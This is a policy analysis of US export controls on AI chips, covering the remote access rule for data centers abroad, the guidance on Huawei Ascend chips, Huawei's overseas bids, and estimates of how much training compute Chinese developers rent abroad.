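| Ownership and other customer checks at the data center | Data center, to its supplier | When BIS asks the supplier |
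| Use of chips for a recommender system | Supplier claiming the exception | In an online report |
| Chips sent to American companies in the five countries | Supplier | Every month |
| Sales that BIS says needed a license after 2023 | Companies that choose to disclose them | Whenever they come forward |
| Start, size or completion of a training run | Nobody | Never, unless BIS asks or makes it a license condition |

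The monthly reports contain detailed product information but concern chips going to American-headquartered companies. BIS would learn about other buyers in the five countries from their suppliers' license applications. In Japan, the rule does not require a supplier to send BIS an application or a monthly report when it ships to an operator below the threshold, although the supplier should have the customer records if BIS asks.

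In the second case, BIS would learn from the license application that Alibaba wanted 1,200 B200s in Malaysia. The Shanghai developer that trains a model on them might not appear in the application, because Alibaba's own nationality is enough to require the license. BIS also would not know whether Alibaba was training anything unless it asked for more information.

### Whether BIS has the authority

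BIS has long controlled what buyers do with exported goods. A supplier already needed a license for an otherwise ordinary product if it knew that the buyer would use the product in certain weapons programs. Section 744.24 fits this pattern when it applies to a new shipment, because a supplier that knows about a chip's use has to get permission to export it.

BIS's authority is less certain when an operator rents out chips it already has. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, reexports and transfers of items, and under BIS's own 2009 advice a rental is none of these. BIS argues that a change of use is a transfer. WilmerHale sees this as an apparent expansion of the agency's power, because BIS would be regulating a service that foreign companies provide outside the United States. BIS's earlier support for a bill on remote access does not help its case.

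Operators with existing rentals have perhaps the best argument. If a Malaysian company began renting chips to Tencent in 2025 and has simply continued, no change of use occurred in 2026 that BIS could call a transfer. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not say which prohibition a license would lift for such an operator. If Tencent uses more than half of the data center, BIS could rely instead on its reading of section 744.23, but that reading is disputed. If Tencent uses less than half, it is hard to see what the operator would be violating.

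The wider advice on cloud computing still appears to apply. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it. Renting an ordinary web server to a Chinese company still does not require an export license.

The rule's authorship is also unusual. According to the announcement from BIS (2026), officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered the rule and drafted it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, told Stan (2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale reads the announcement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The unusual authorship does not make the rule unlawful, but BIS has to interpret and enforce a text from which it seems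 to be distancing itself.

### Whether BIS can enforce it

Remote access is harder to police than smuggling. An inspector who visits a data center can count the chips, but needs contracts and account records to tell whether they are rented to a Chinese company. Even counting chips has not led to quick action, since Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List more than two years after a BIS official visited its Malaysian data center.

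The rule deals with this by making suppliers do much of the investigation, which could work fairly well for the largest deals. A supplier of thousands of Blackwell chips usually knows something about the business behind the order, and an operator that describes its only large customer as "one of the world's largest cloud service providers" has not given enough information to identify that customer. BIS can also pressure a few American chip and server companies more easily than it can pressure hundreds of foreign data centers.

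Suppliers have less influence once they have delivered the chips. An operator can pass its checks in December and take on a Chinese customer in June, possibly through an intermediary in Tokyo or Singapore. Its supplier may not find out until the operator orders more equipment. An operator with no further orders to place could be tempted to keep quiet, particularly if its Chinese customer has paid several years in advance.

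The rule leaves important terms undefined, so BIS will have to answer many questions from companies that want to comply. But even before the rule, Commerce was emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry, according to Powers (2026), *Mind the Gap*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Less engagement makes honest mistakes more likely. It also slows down operators that need a license by February and do not know what proof of a customer's ownership BIS would accept.

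### How Alibaba and Tencent have responded

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, called the restrictions "unfortunate" and told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, acknowledged that the rule would affect data center construction and create uncertainty for products and services in 2027 (Fong, *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole*). Fong thinks this could slow Alibaba's 20-gigawatt expansion plan.

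These statements are fairly good evidence that the companies expect the rule to hurt them, because executives do not usually exaggerate bad news to shareholders. The possible loss is large. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October that overseas rentals could account for about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, CNA reports. That estimate predates the rule, and how much of this computing power China loses depends on how many licenses BIS grants and how many operators ignore the requirement.

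Both companies are turning to Chinese chips. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips from its own semiconductor unit, T-Head, according to Fong, and expects domestic chips to make up most of its new AI processors from 2027. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The report does not specify how much of that money will go to data centers outside China.

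## Chinese-made accelerators in data centers abroad

The remote access rule applies to American chips, so it would not seem to cover a data center full of Huawei Ascends. But on 13 May 2025, BIS warned that anyone who uses certain Chinese accelerators, anywhere in the world, risks violating US export law. By BIS's reading, the Shanghai developer could be violating the EAR even if it trained its model on Ascend chips in Malaysia. For now, a shortage of the chips probably does more than the warning to keep them out of foreign data centers.

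### How American law could reach an Ascend chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. The guidance applies to any chip that is powerful enough to fall under the EAR's main control on AI chips and comes from a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. A sufficiently powerful chip from Alibaba's T-Head would therefore be covered.

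The reasoning has five steps:

1. The EAR cover some foreign-made goods if American technology went into making them. BIS thinks that the designers of these chips probably used American software, or that the factory used machines derived from American technology, or both.
2. Someone therefore probably needed a license when the designer sent its files to the factory, and again when the factory sent back the finished chips. The involvement of a company with certain Entity List designations, such as Huawei, could also have required one.
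3. If nobody had a license, making the chip probably violated the EAR.
4. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service an item subject to the EAR with "knowledge" of a violation connected with it.
5. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, and BIS has now told the whole world that the probability is high.

In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, Lichtenbaum (2025) traces the approach behind BIS's guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips to the invasion of Ukraine, when BIS published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia or Belarus in apparent violation of US rules. A company that serviced a listed plane could no longer claim ignorance. Lichtenbaum, who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, thinks the Ascend guidance works the same way.

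The first three steps are presumptions, and BIS gives no evidence about how any particular chip was made. A user can overcome the presumption by showing that the designer and the factory had the necessary licenses, but Huawei is unlikely to have them. The first step would also fail for a chip made entirely without American software or equipment. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has called complete self-sufficiency in chips the way forward, so the legal argument may weaken as Chinese chipmaking improves.

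### Who would be liable

Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* says the guidance amounts to a ban for both US and non-US persons. The usual license exceptions do not apply. A company that wants to use the chips needs a waiver of General Prohibition 10, which Mondaq places under section 764.5(g) of the EAR. Penalties can include fines, imprisonment and loss of access to American exports. BIS promises not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to test its capabilities.

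In the Malaysian example, a Chinese cloud provider that runs Ascend servers uses the chips and may also have bought them. A bank that lends for the chips finances them, and a landlord arguably stores them. The Shanghai developer's position is less clear because the guidance does not discuss remote customers. The developer could cite BIS's 2009 advice on cloud computing, but that advice depended on shipment, and General Prohibition 10 also bans use.

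According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have told industry groups that they will treat most activities connected with such a chip as raising an issue under the prohibition. The officials' examples include supplying a part that another company will build into an Ascend server and updating software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, since a company that supplies a part for a server is arguably neither using nor servicing the chip inside it.

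If Ascend chips are subject to the EAR, as BIS contends, the remote access rule's license requirement for large rentals to Chinese companies should apply to them too. The rule keeps the provision under which an advanced foreign-made chip that is subject to the EAR remains so after someone builds it into a foreign server, according to National Law Review. The newer Ascend 950DT performs about one petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second) at 8-bit precision, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. That is about 8,000 TPP, so roughly 1,500 of these chips would reach the threshold. An operator seems unlikely to apply for a license, since it would be asking BIS to license chips that BIS believes were illegal from the start.

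It is unclear whether BIS has penalized anyone under the guidance, but US officials have used it as a warning. When Huawei bid to supply Ascend chips to Egypt in August 2026, the US government warned of legal consequences for using Huawei's AI chips without US approval, according to the Korean journalist 최's *중화웨이, 이집트에 최첨단 AI 칩 2천개 공급 제안*.

The warning should matter most to companies that could lose US suppliers or business. A Malaysian telecom company that also buys Nvidia chips, or a bank with American business, has good reason to avoid Ascends. Huawei has much less reason to care because it has been under US trade restrictions since 2019. It has deployed more than 1,000 systems containing the 910C, one of the three chips BIS named, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*, a Reuters report in French.

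The guidance also does not require anyone to report a training run. A company applying for a waiver would presumably have to tell BIS about the chips, but a company that ignores the prohibition would not file anything.

### What Huawei has offered and delivered

These are the known offers and deployments, all of them Huawei's.

| Place | Date | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | August 2026 | 2,008 Ascends | Bid; no known award |
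| Malaysia | September 2026 | Ascend 910C, number unknown | Government considering them |
| Latin America | June 2026 | No figure | Huawei considering it |
| Gulf and Southeast Asia | Over a year to August 2026 | No figure | Huawei's attempts failed |
| Hong Kong, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore | 2025 | AI Compute Service, hardware not specified | In service |
| Unnamed countries | By September 2026 | "Limited" volumes | Supplied, according to Huawei |

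The Egyptian bid is the best documented because Bloomberg saw the papers. Huawei offered 1,408 chips from its Ascend 950 series for a training cloud, and 600 more, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two clusters that would run trained models. It proposed to finish within 12 months, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为投标埃及算力中心项目 据报已引起华盛顿警觉* (2026). Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) identifies the training chips as 950DTs and compares the package to a few hundred of Nvidia's best GPUs. That comparison looks right, since 2,008 chips at 8,000 TPP each come to about 16 million TPP, or roughly 450 B200s.

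Huawei bid with iFLYTEK, the speech company that used Huawei's overseas AI Compute Service to train a language model. 최 reports that they proposed systems that would draw on Egypt's population database to recognize people and vehicles and monitor cities. A foreign developer might have little chance of renting the computing capacity even if Huawei wins.

The State Department responded by trying to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, as Stan (2026) reported in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. But there was no public evidence that the three companies had agreed or that Egypt had received a formal American offer, according to elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA*. Meanwhile, Egypt was discussing data centers with a group of American developers. It is unclear which supplier Egypt will choose.

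Malaysia could become a larger customer. Its government was seriously evaluating the Ascend 910C for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) sovereign AI project, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, which carries a September 2026 Bloomberg report. If it chose the chip, it would be the first government outside China known to have officially chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones. BIS had named the 910C in its warning and could respond through its new licenses for American chips going to Malaysia, since it considers how well the country cooperates on enforcement when it reviews applications.

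Bloomberg's sources described the Egyptian bid as potentially the first known export of Ascends. Three weeks later, Xu said that Huawei was already supplying some countries where demand was especially strong. Both accounts may be true if Huawei's earlier sales were small and unannounced, or if Xu was counting chips that Huawei had put in its own cloud regions. The head of Huawei's cloud business in Latin America has said only that the company is considering deploying Ascends there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

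It is unclear whether Alibaba will install T-Head chips in any of its regions abroad.

### How the chips compare for training

Training a large model splits the work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. Each chip's speed matters, but so do its memory and its connections to the others. This table uses figures from Tom's Hardware but halves the 8-bit performance figures for both Nvidia chips. The article lists Nvidia's H200 at four petaflops at 8-bit precision, while the chip's TPP of about 16,000 implies only two. The higher figure probably assumes a technique that skips zeros in the calculation.

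| Chip | Release | 8-bit petaflops | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 2 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | 5 | 279 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | 2 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |

Huawei's 950DT has about as much memory as Nvidia's H200 but half the computing speed, and it would take five 950DTs to match the speed of one B300. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, the 960DT will match the H200's speed more than three years after Nvidia released the H200.

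Networking is Huawei's strength, and the links on its 950DT carry slightly more data than those on Nvidia's B300. Huawei says that communication between machines can take up more than 40 percent of training time in conventional systems, so faster links can make up for some of the slower arithmetic. Its planned Ascend 960 system connects up to 4,096 chips, and Huawei wants to combine these systems into clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. An Ascend cluster uses more electricity than an Nvidia cluster because it needs many more chips to do the same work. Tom's Hardware expects the extra power use to make Huawei much less competitive wherever customers can buy from Nvidia or AMD.

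Software is harder to compare. Nvidia's lead depends on CUDA, its widely used programming platform. Huawei reports that 5,200 developers a month work on software for its chips, and that developers have trained more than 40 models directly on its platform. Large-scale training on Chinese chips is therefore possible, and Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips. But leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still relied largely on Nvidia for training in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Xu expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027.

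### How many chips China can spare

Huawei's Xu told reporters on 17 September 2026 that the company did not have "enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China" and therefore had no plan for a full international expansion. Huawei has an interest in appearing to be in demand, but it is also trying to win contracts in Egypt and Malaysia, and it gains little by telling foreign customers that it is short of chips.

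Xu did not say how large the shortage is, so it has to be estimated from orders and prices. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, about 80 times as many as Huawei offered Egypt. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, citing tight component supply. The 910C is probably easier to get. Huawei has installed at least 384,000 910C chips if each of the 1,000 systems it has deployed contains 384, as its CloudMatrix384 does, but it may be counting smaller systems too.

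In January 2026, China approved imports of more than 400,000 Nvidia H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Matching the arithmetic throughput of those chips would take about 800,000 of Huawei's 950DTs. Nvidia has since reportedly stopped shipping the H200 to China, so some of that demand will fall on Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

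Even during a shortage, Huawei could divert a few thousand chips to a foreign government for political reasons or to establish itself in a new market. The Egyptian bid looks like an example. But supplying a foreign training cluster of 50,000 chips would mean turning away a large Chinese customer.

### What the foundry provisions add

The remote access rule also tightens controls on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already revised the checks that foundries and packaging companies make, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under that revision, BIS presumes that any logic chip a foundry makes with a process of 16/14 nanometers or smaller is an advanced accelerator for data centers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due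 Diligence Measures*.

A foundry could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved the designer or if the designer qualified as "authorized." The foundry could also package the chip itself outside China and the other D:5 countries and attest to its characteristics, or an approved packaging company could do something similar. The 2026 rule largely removes the two packaging options for designers from China, several other groups of countries, and the five countries that now need licenses for American chips. BIS looks separately at where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so designing the chip in Singapore does not exempt a Chinese company from this restriction.

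A new provision also requires a license to ship such a chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight notes that only designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain groups of mostly allied countries can qualify as authorized. If T-Head asked a Taiwanese foundry to make accelerators and deliver them directly to Alibaba's region in Johor, the foundry would need a license even though the chips never went to China.

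This will probably have little direct effect on the Ascend, because Huawei depends on SMIC, a Chinese foundry that is unlikely to ask BIS for permission to supply it. Tom's Hardware links Huawei's supply problems to SMIC's difficulty in expanding 7-nanometer production. The indirect effect could be larger, because Chinese designers that lose access to foreign foundries will compete with Huawei for the same Chinese production lines, which would leave even fewer chips to export.

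### Whether US rules push data centers toward Chinese chips

Critics of export controls often argue that foreign data centers that cannot get Nvidia chips will buy Chinese ones instead. The US government takes the risk seriously. Lichtenbaum reads the Ascend guidance as an attempt to deter companies from replacing American-designed chips with Chinese ones, and the hurried counter-bid in Egypt had the same purpose. The critics' argument is plausible for a government that wants a few thousand chips under its own control and dislikes asking Washington for a license. But Malaysia and Egypt were both considering Huawei before the remote access rule existed, so their interest is not evidence that the rule pushes buyers toward Chinese chips.

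Before the rule, ByteDance planned to rent about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, at a hardware cost of more than $2.5 billion. Matching their computing power would take about 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, the same number DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia. If Huawei is already turning Chinese customers away, it could not supply both projects any time soon.

There is also less reason to put Chinese chips in Malaysia. Chinese developers went there largely for Nvidia chips, and if they have to train on Ascends anyway, they can do it in China without moving data across borders or relying on a data center operator worried about General Prohibition 10. Tighter US rules are therefore more likely to bring training back to China than to fill Malaysian data centers with Huawei's chips. Serving foreign users is a better reason to send chips abroad. ByteDance earns about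 a quarter of its revenue outside China and wanted some of the Malaysian capacity for its global customers, but that work mostly involves running trained models.

This could change in 2027 or 2028 if Chinese production grows faster than demand. A cut in the price of the 950DT would be an early sign, since Huawei would have little reason to keep its 60 percent increase if it had chips to spare. The number of Ascends delivered to a single foreign site would be better evidence. Two thousand in Egypt would be a political success for Huawei, but 20,000 in Johor would give a developer about as much computing power as 4,400 B200s. Malaysia's trade ministry might learn of such a shipment before anyone in Washington, if its planned disclosure requirement covers Chinese accelerators as well as Nvidia's.

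## How large a training run fits, and how much compute is involved

A cluster at the remote access rule's threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP is small for training a large model. It would take about 386 days to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26, the two figures common in laws on AI developers. The clusters that Chinese companies have rented or planned to rent abroad are roughly 7 to 100 times as large.

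### From TPP to training compute

Dividing a cluster's aggregate TPP by the bit length of its arithmetic gives its peak speed in trillions of operations a second. Real training runs are slower, because chips wait for data and for results from other chips, and some of them break down. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilization. The conversion is therefore:

training compute = (aggregate TPP ÷ bit length) × 10^12 × utilization × seconds

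At 16-bit precision, 12,000,000 TPP equals a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. At 40 percent utilization, the cluster performs 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 2.6 × 10^22 a day.

The next table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters, using National Law Review's figures of 15,832 TPP for an H100 and 36,000 for a B200. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, asked at least one European data center about clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly to run finished models but also for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. One row is based on that inquiry and assumes the chips would be B200s.

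| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's proposed training cloud in Egypt, 1,408 Ascend 950DTs | 11 million | 411 | 4,110 |
| Remote access threshold, 758 H100s | 12 million | 386 | 3,858 |
| INF Tech in Jakarta, 2,300 B200s | 83 million | 56 | 559 |
| Moonshot's inquiry, 8,000 B200s | 288 million | 16 | 161 |
| Datasection, 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 9 | 86 |
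| ByteDance's plan for Malaysia, 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 4 | 36 |

The Datasection row is a best case for Tencent because the company reportedly rents only some of those chips. The chips are also split between Osaka and Sydney, and a training run across both cities would lose time sending results between them.

Training runs seldom last a year, because better chips and methods would overtake them. In 90 days, a cluster at the threshold could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, INF Tech's cluster about 1.6 × 10^25, and all of Datasection's chips together about 10^26.

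The results are sensitive to both assumptions. Eight-bit arithmetic doubles the peak speed, and many developers now use it for part of their training. These are the days that 2,300 B200s would need to reach 10^25:

| Utilization | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 75 | 37 |
| 40 percent | 56 | 28 |
| 50 percent | 45 | 22 |

A training run rarely gets the full benefit of 8-bit arithmetic, because some steps need higher precision and faster chips are idle more of the time. The 16-bit column is therefore a reasonable guide even for a developer that uses both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

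The conversion also overstates the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's B300. National Law Review lists the chip at 54,000 TPP, which would imply 6.75 petaflops at 8 bits, but its actual 8-bit speed is about 5 petaflops. The TPP figure probably reflects 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them. A cluster of 223 B300s would reach the legal threshold but would need about 520 days to perform 10^25 operations at 16 bits, a third longer than the H100 cluster.

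A developer could also rent from several operators, staying below the threshold with each. Five rentals of 300 B200s each would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 86 days if they worked as well as a single cluster, which would require very fast links between the operators.

### What Chinese models have needed

One argument against controlling rentals, as Tan presents it, is that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips were enough to fine-tune frontier models but "orders of magnitude fewer" than it would need to train new ones. Fine-tuning adjusts an already trained model, which takes much less computing power than training a new one.

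DeepSeek's V3 model is a good test, because the company published the details in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, a common rule of thumb, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. DeepSeek therefore averaged about 33 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak, even though it used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work, so assuming 40 percent is slightly generous.

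The same rule gives about 4.8 × 10^24 operations for Alibaba's largest open Qwen3 model and 3.0 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2, both from 2025. INF Tech's cluster could perform any of these three runs in 17 to 27 days. A cluster at the remote access threshold would need about four to six months. So 2,300 B200s could have trained some of the best Chinese models of 2024 and 2025 from scratch, and the argument in Tan's article is wrong about training new models in general.

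Training the very largest models would take far more chips than INF Tech had. Finishing a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 14,300 B200s, six times what INF Tech had. A run of 10^27 operations in the same time would take about 143,000, or 62 times what INF Tech had.

These estimates leave out experiments, failed runs and most of the training that follows the main run, so they understate the total compute a developer needs. They also describe models that are one to two years old. Newer models have probably used more, but how much more is uncertain. If the 2026 models took ten times as much, or 3 to 5 × 10^25 operations, INF Tech's cluster would need five and a half to nine months to train one. All of Datasection's chips together could train one in four to six weeks.

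There is some evidence that recent Chinese models were developed on Blackwell chips, which China cannot legally import. Business Standard reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all used them for their latest models. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* says his analysis covers six models and points out that the chips must have been rented or smuggled. If DePue is right, we know which chips the companies used, but not how many or where.

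An estimate of demand gives a rough upper limit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* put the Chinese industry's training needs in April 2026 at the equivalent of about 128,000 H100s. Running 80 percent of the time at 40 percent utilization, that many chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. That is enough for 13 training runs of 10^26 operations each, if no compute went to experiments. The author admits to "vibes-based guessing", so the estimate deserves limited weight.

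### How much of China's computing power is abroad

Researchers usually measure total compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. This measure can mislead because it ignores memory, networking and software. Nvidia's H20 counts as only about 15 percent of an H100, but it is arguably better at running finished models, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out.

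The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Institute for Progress's study of October 2026. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of a *South China Morning Post* report, gives the main figures:

| H100-equivalents | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| China's total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Remote access as a share | 22 percent | 32 percent |

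Newspapers have rounded these shares to a quarter and a third. The institute reached the total by adding Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity. It expects about 65 percent of the 2027 total to come from American-designed chips. If all the remote capacity runs on such chips, about half of the computing power Chinese companies can get from American-designed chips would be in other companies' data centers.

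The first two sources are fairly easy to count, since Nvidia is a listed company and China's chip factories have limited capacity. Smuggling and remote access are much harder to count, and by the institute's figures they make up over 40 percent of the supply. The forecast for 2027 also assumes that overseas rentals will keep growing, which was reasonable in October but is doubtful now. The institute wants tighter controls on foreign cloud access, so it has some incentive to produce a high estimate, but other researchers have reached similar figures.

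| Estimate | Remote access, H100-equivalents | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | About 1 million | More than a third |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 1.0 million | 22 percent |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About a fifth |
| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | 670,000 to 9 million | Not given |

The first three estimates agree on the amount of remote access and differ mainly on the rest of China's computing power. In April, ChinaTalk estimated China's total at 2.8 million, with 90 percent confidence that it lay between 1.8 and 4.8 million. By November, its new model implied a total of around 6 million, if the 1.2 million is roughly the whole rented pool. China can hardly have doubled its computing power in seven months, so much of the increase must come from the change in method. Any claim that remote access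 supplies "a third" or "a fifth" of China's computing power therefore depends as much on the estimate of domestic chips as on the estimate of rentals.

The range in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* is wide because its upper limit is all the world's cloud capacity that American AI companies don't rent. The paper estimates that the true figure is probably near 670,000 if press reports are accurate, but those reports would miss any rental that nobody has leaked.

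Satellite images and permits can reveal a large data center even when its contracts are secret, so counting sites is a useful check. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, ChinaTalk found that sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor (DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas centers and Bridge Data Centres' MY06) hold 94 percent of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites with probable Chinese tenants.

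That averages over 200,000 H100-equivalents per site, assuming the new capacity is distributed like the rest. A company with one such site to itself could perform 10^26 operations in about 15 days and 10^27 in about five months. These are much larger runs than INF Tech or even Datasection could support. But the tenants may use most of the chips to answer users' queries, and several companies may share a site.

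Estimates of smuggling help check the rest of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, the Institute for Progress attributes about 900,000 H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of China's supply, to smuggling. That is consistent with Epoch's estimate plus another year of smuggling. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips combined make up almost half of the total, though his estimate may draw on some of the same data.

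### What the new rule does to the forecast

The Institute for Progress expected remote access to provide 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that China would gain in 2027. If the remote access rule froze rentals at their 2026 level and nothing replaced the lost growth, China's total at the end of 2027 would be 7.0 million instead of 8.8 million. If the rule ended all rentals, the total would be 6.0 million, 30 percent more than in 2026. The rule can therefore slow China's growth a good deal, but stopping that growth would also require action on the other sources.

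ChinaTalk measures the effect as a delay in when China's large clusters reach a given amount of computing power. It counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips because, it argues, frontier training needs clusters that large. INF Tech's cluster would just qualify, which also counts against the fine-tuning argument. By this measure, rented chips are about a third of what China can use for its most advanced models. Every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop roughly half of the rented computing power.

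Whether it will do so is the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's model and explains about half the spread in its results. Nearly all the visible rentals are large enough to need a license, but BIS could approve many of them, and operators could hide others behind intermediaries. The exception for recommender systems would also exempt a large part of the Johor capacity if BIS accepted that ByteDance uses the chips there only to recommend videos. DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which is probably ByteDance. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, warned that a broad reading would make the exception "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

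Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates the effect of a wider set of measures. If Washington enforced its controls on remote access and smuggling and also withdrew licenses for H200 sales to China, American computing power in 2027 would be 12 times China's instead of 6 times. Doubling the ratio means roughly halving China's supply, which is consistent with Grunewald's estimate. Rhodium thinks a muddled middle course is more likely. By 2030, even with robust enforcement, the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mainly on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

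Chinese companies may also find new places to rent computing capacity. Guo Shan, of the consultancy Hutong Research, told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan. Shipments of advanced chips to five countries now need a license unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Japan and Kazakhstan are not among the five, but the rule's limit on large rentals to Chinese companies applies in both.

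### Chinese-owned clouds and other companies' chips

Because of the 2023 rule, most of the Nvidia capacity that Chinese companies use abroad probably belongs to someone else. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* reports that a data center executive in Singapore told the *Financial Times* that leasing was "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

Alibaba and ByteDance applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a disclosure by the House of Representatives on 19 November 2026. BIS returned all the applications without action. The chips would have roughly doubled the computing power that China gets from abroad, and Chinese companies would have owned all of the added capacity.

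The chips that Chinese providers already own abroad include any advanced Nvidia chips they bought before the 2023 rule and a small number of Huawei's Ascends. The 1,408 training chips in Huawei's Egyptian bid equal about 700 H100s, and all 2,008 chips in the bid equal no more than about 1,000, so Chinese-made chips probably add little to the total so far. There is no sound basis for estimating the number of older Nvidia chips, because Alibaba and Tencent do not publish how many accelerators their regions have.

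The site data don't show whether ByteDance owns or rents the chips either. DayOne is a landlord, and its revenue from ByteDance could be rent for halls where the servers were installed by ByteDance or by a company that leases chips to it. Estimates of remote access count such capacity as rented from others, which is likely but not certain.

It is also impossible to estimate how much of their rented capacity Alibaba and Tencent resell to cloud customers. If they resold 5 percent of 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a customer could use those 60,000 to perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. If they keep all of it for their own models, Qwen and Hunyuan, the Shanghai developer in the earlier examples would have to rent elsewhere, even if its cloud provider has many Nvidia chips in Johor.

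## Which reporting duties a large training run meets, wherever it takes place

A Chinese developer that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in Malaysia must notify the European Commission if it plans to offer the model in the EU. It does not have to report the run to any American authority, because the run is too small for the state laws on large AI models and no federal requirement to report training runs is in force.

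| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Who must report | Company that places the model on the EU market under its own name | Developer; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developer; most duties apply only to large ones |
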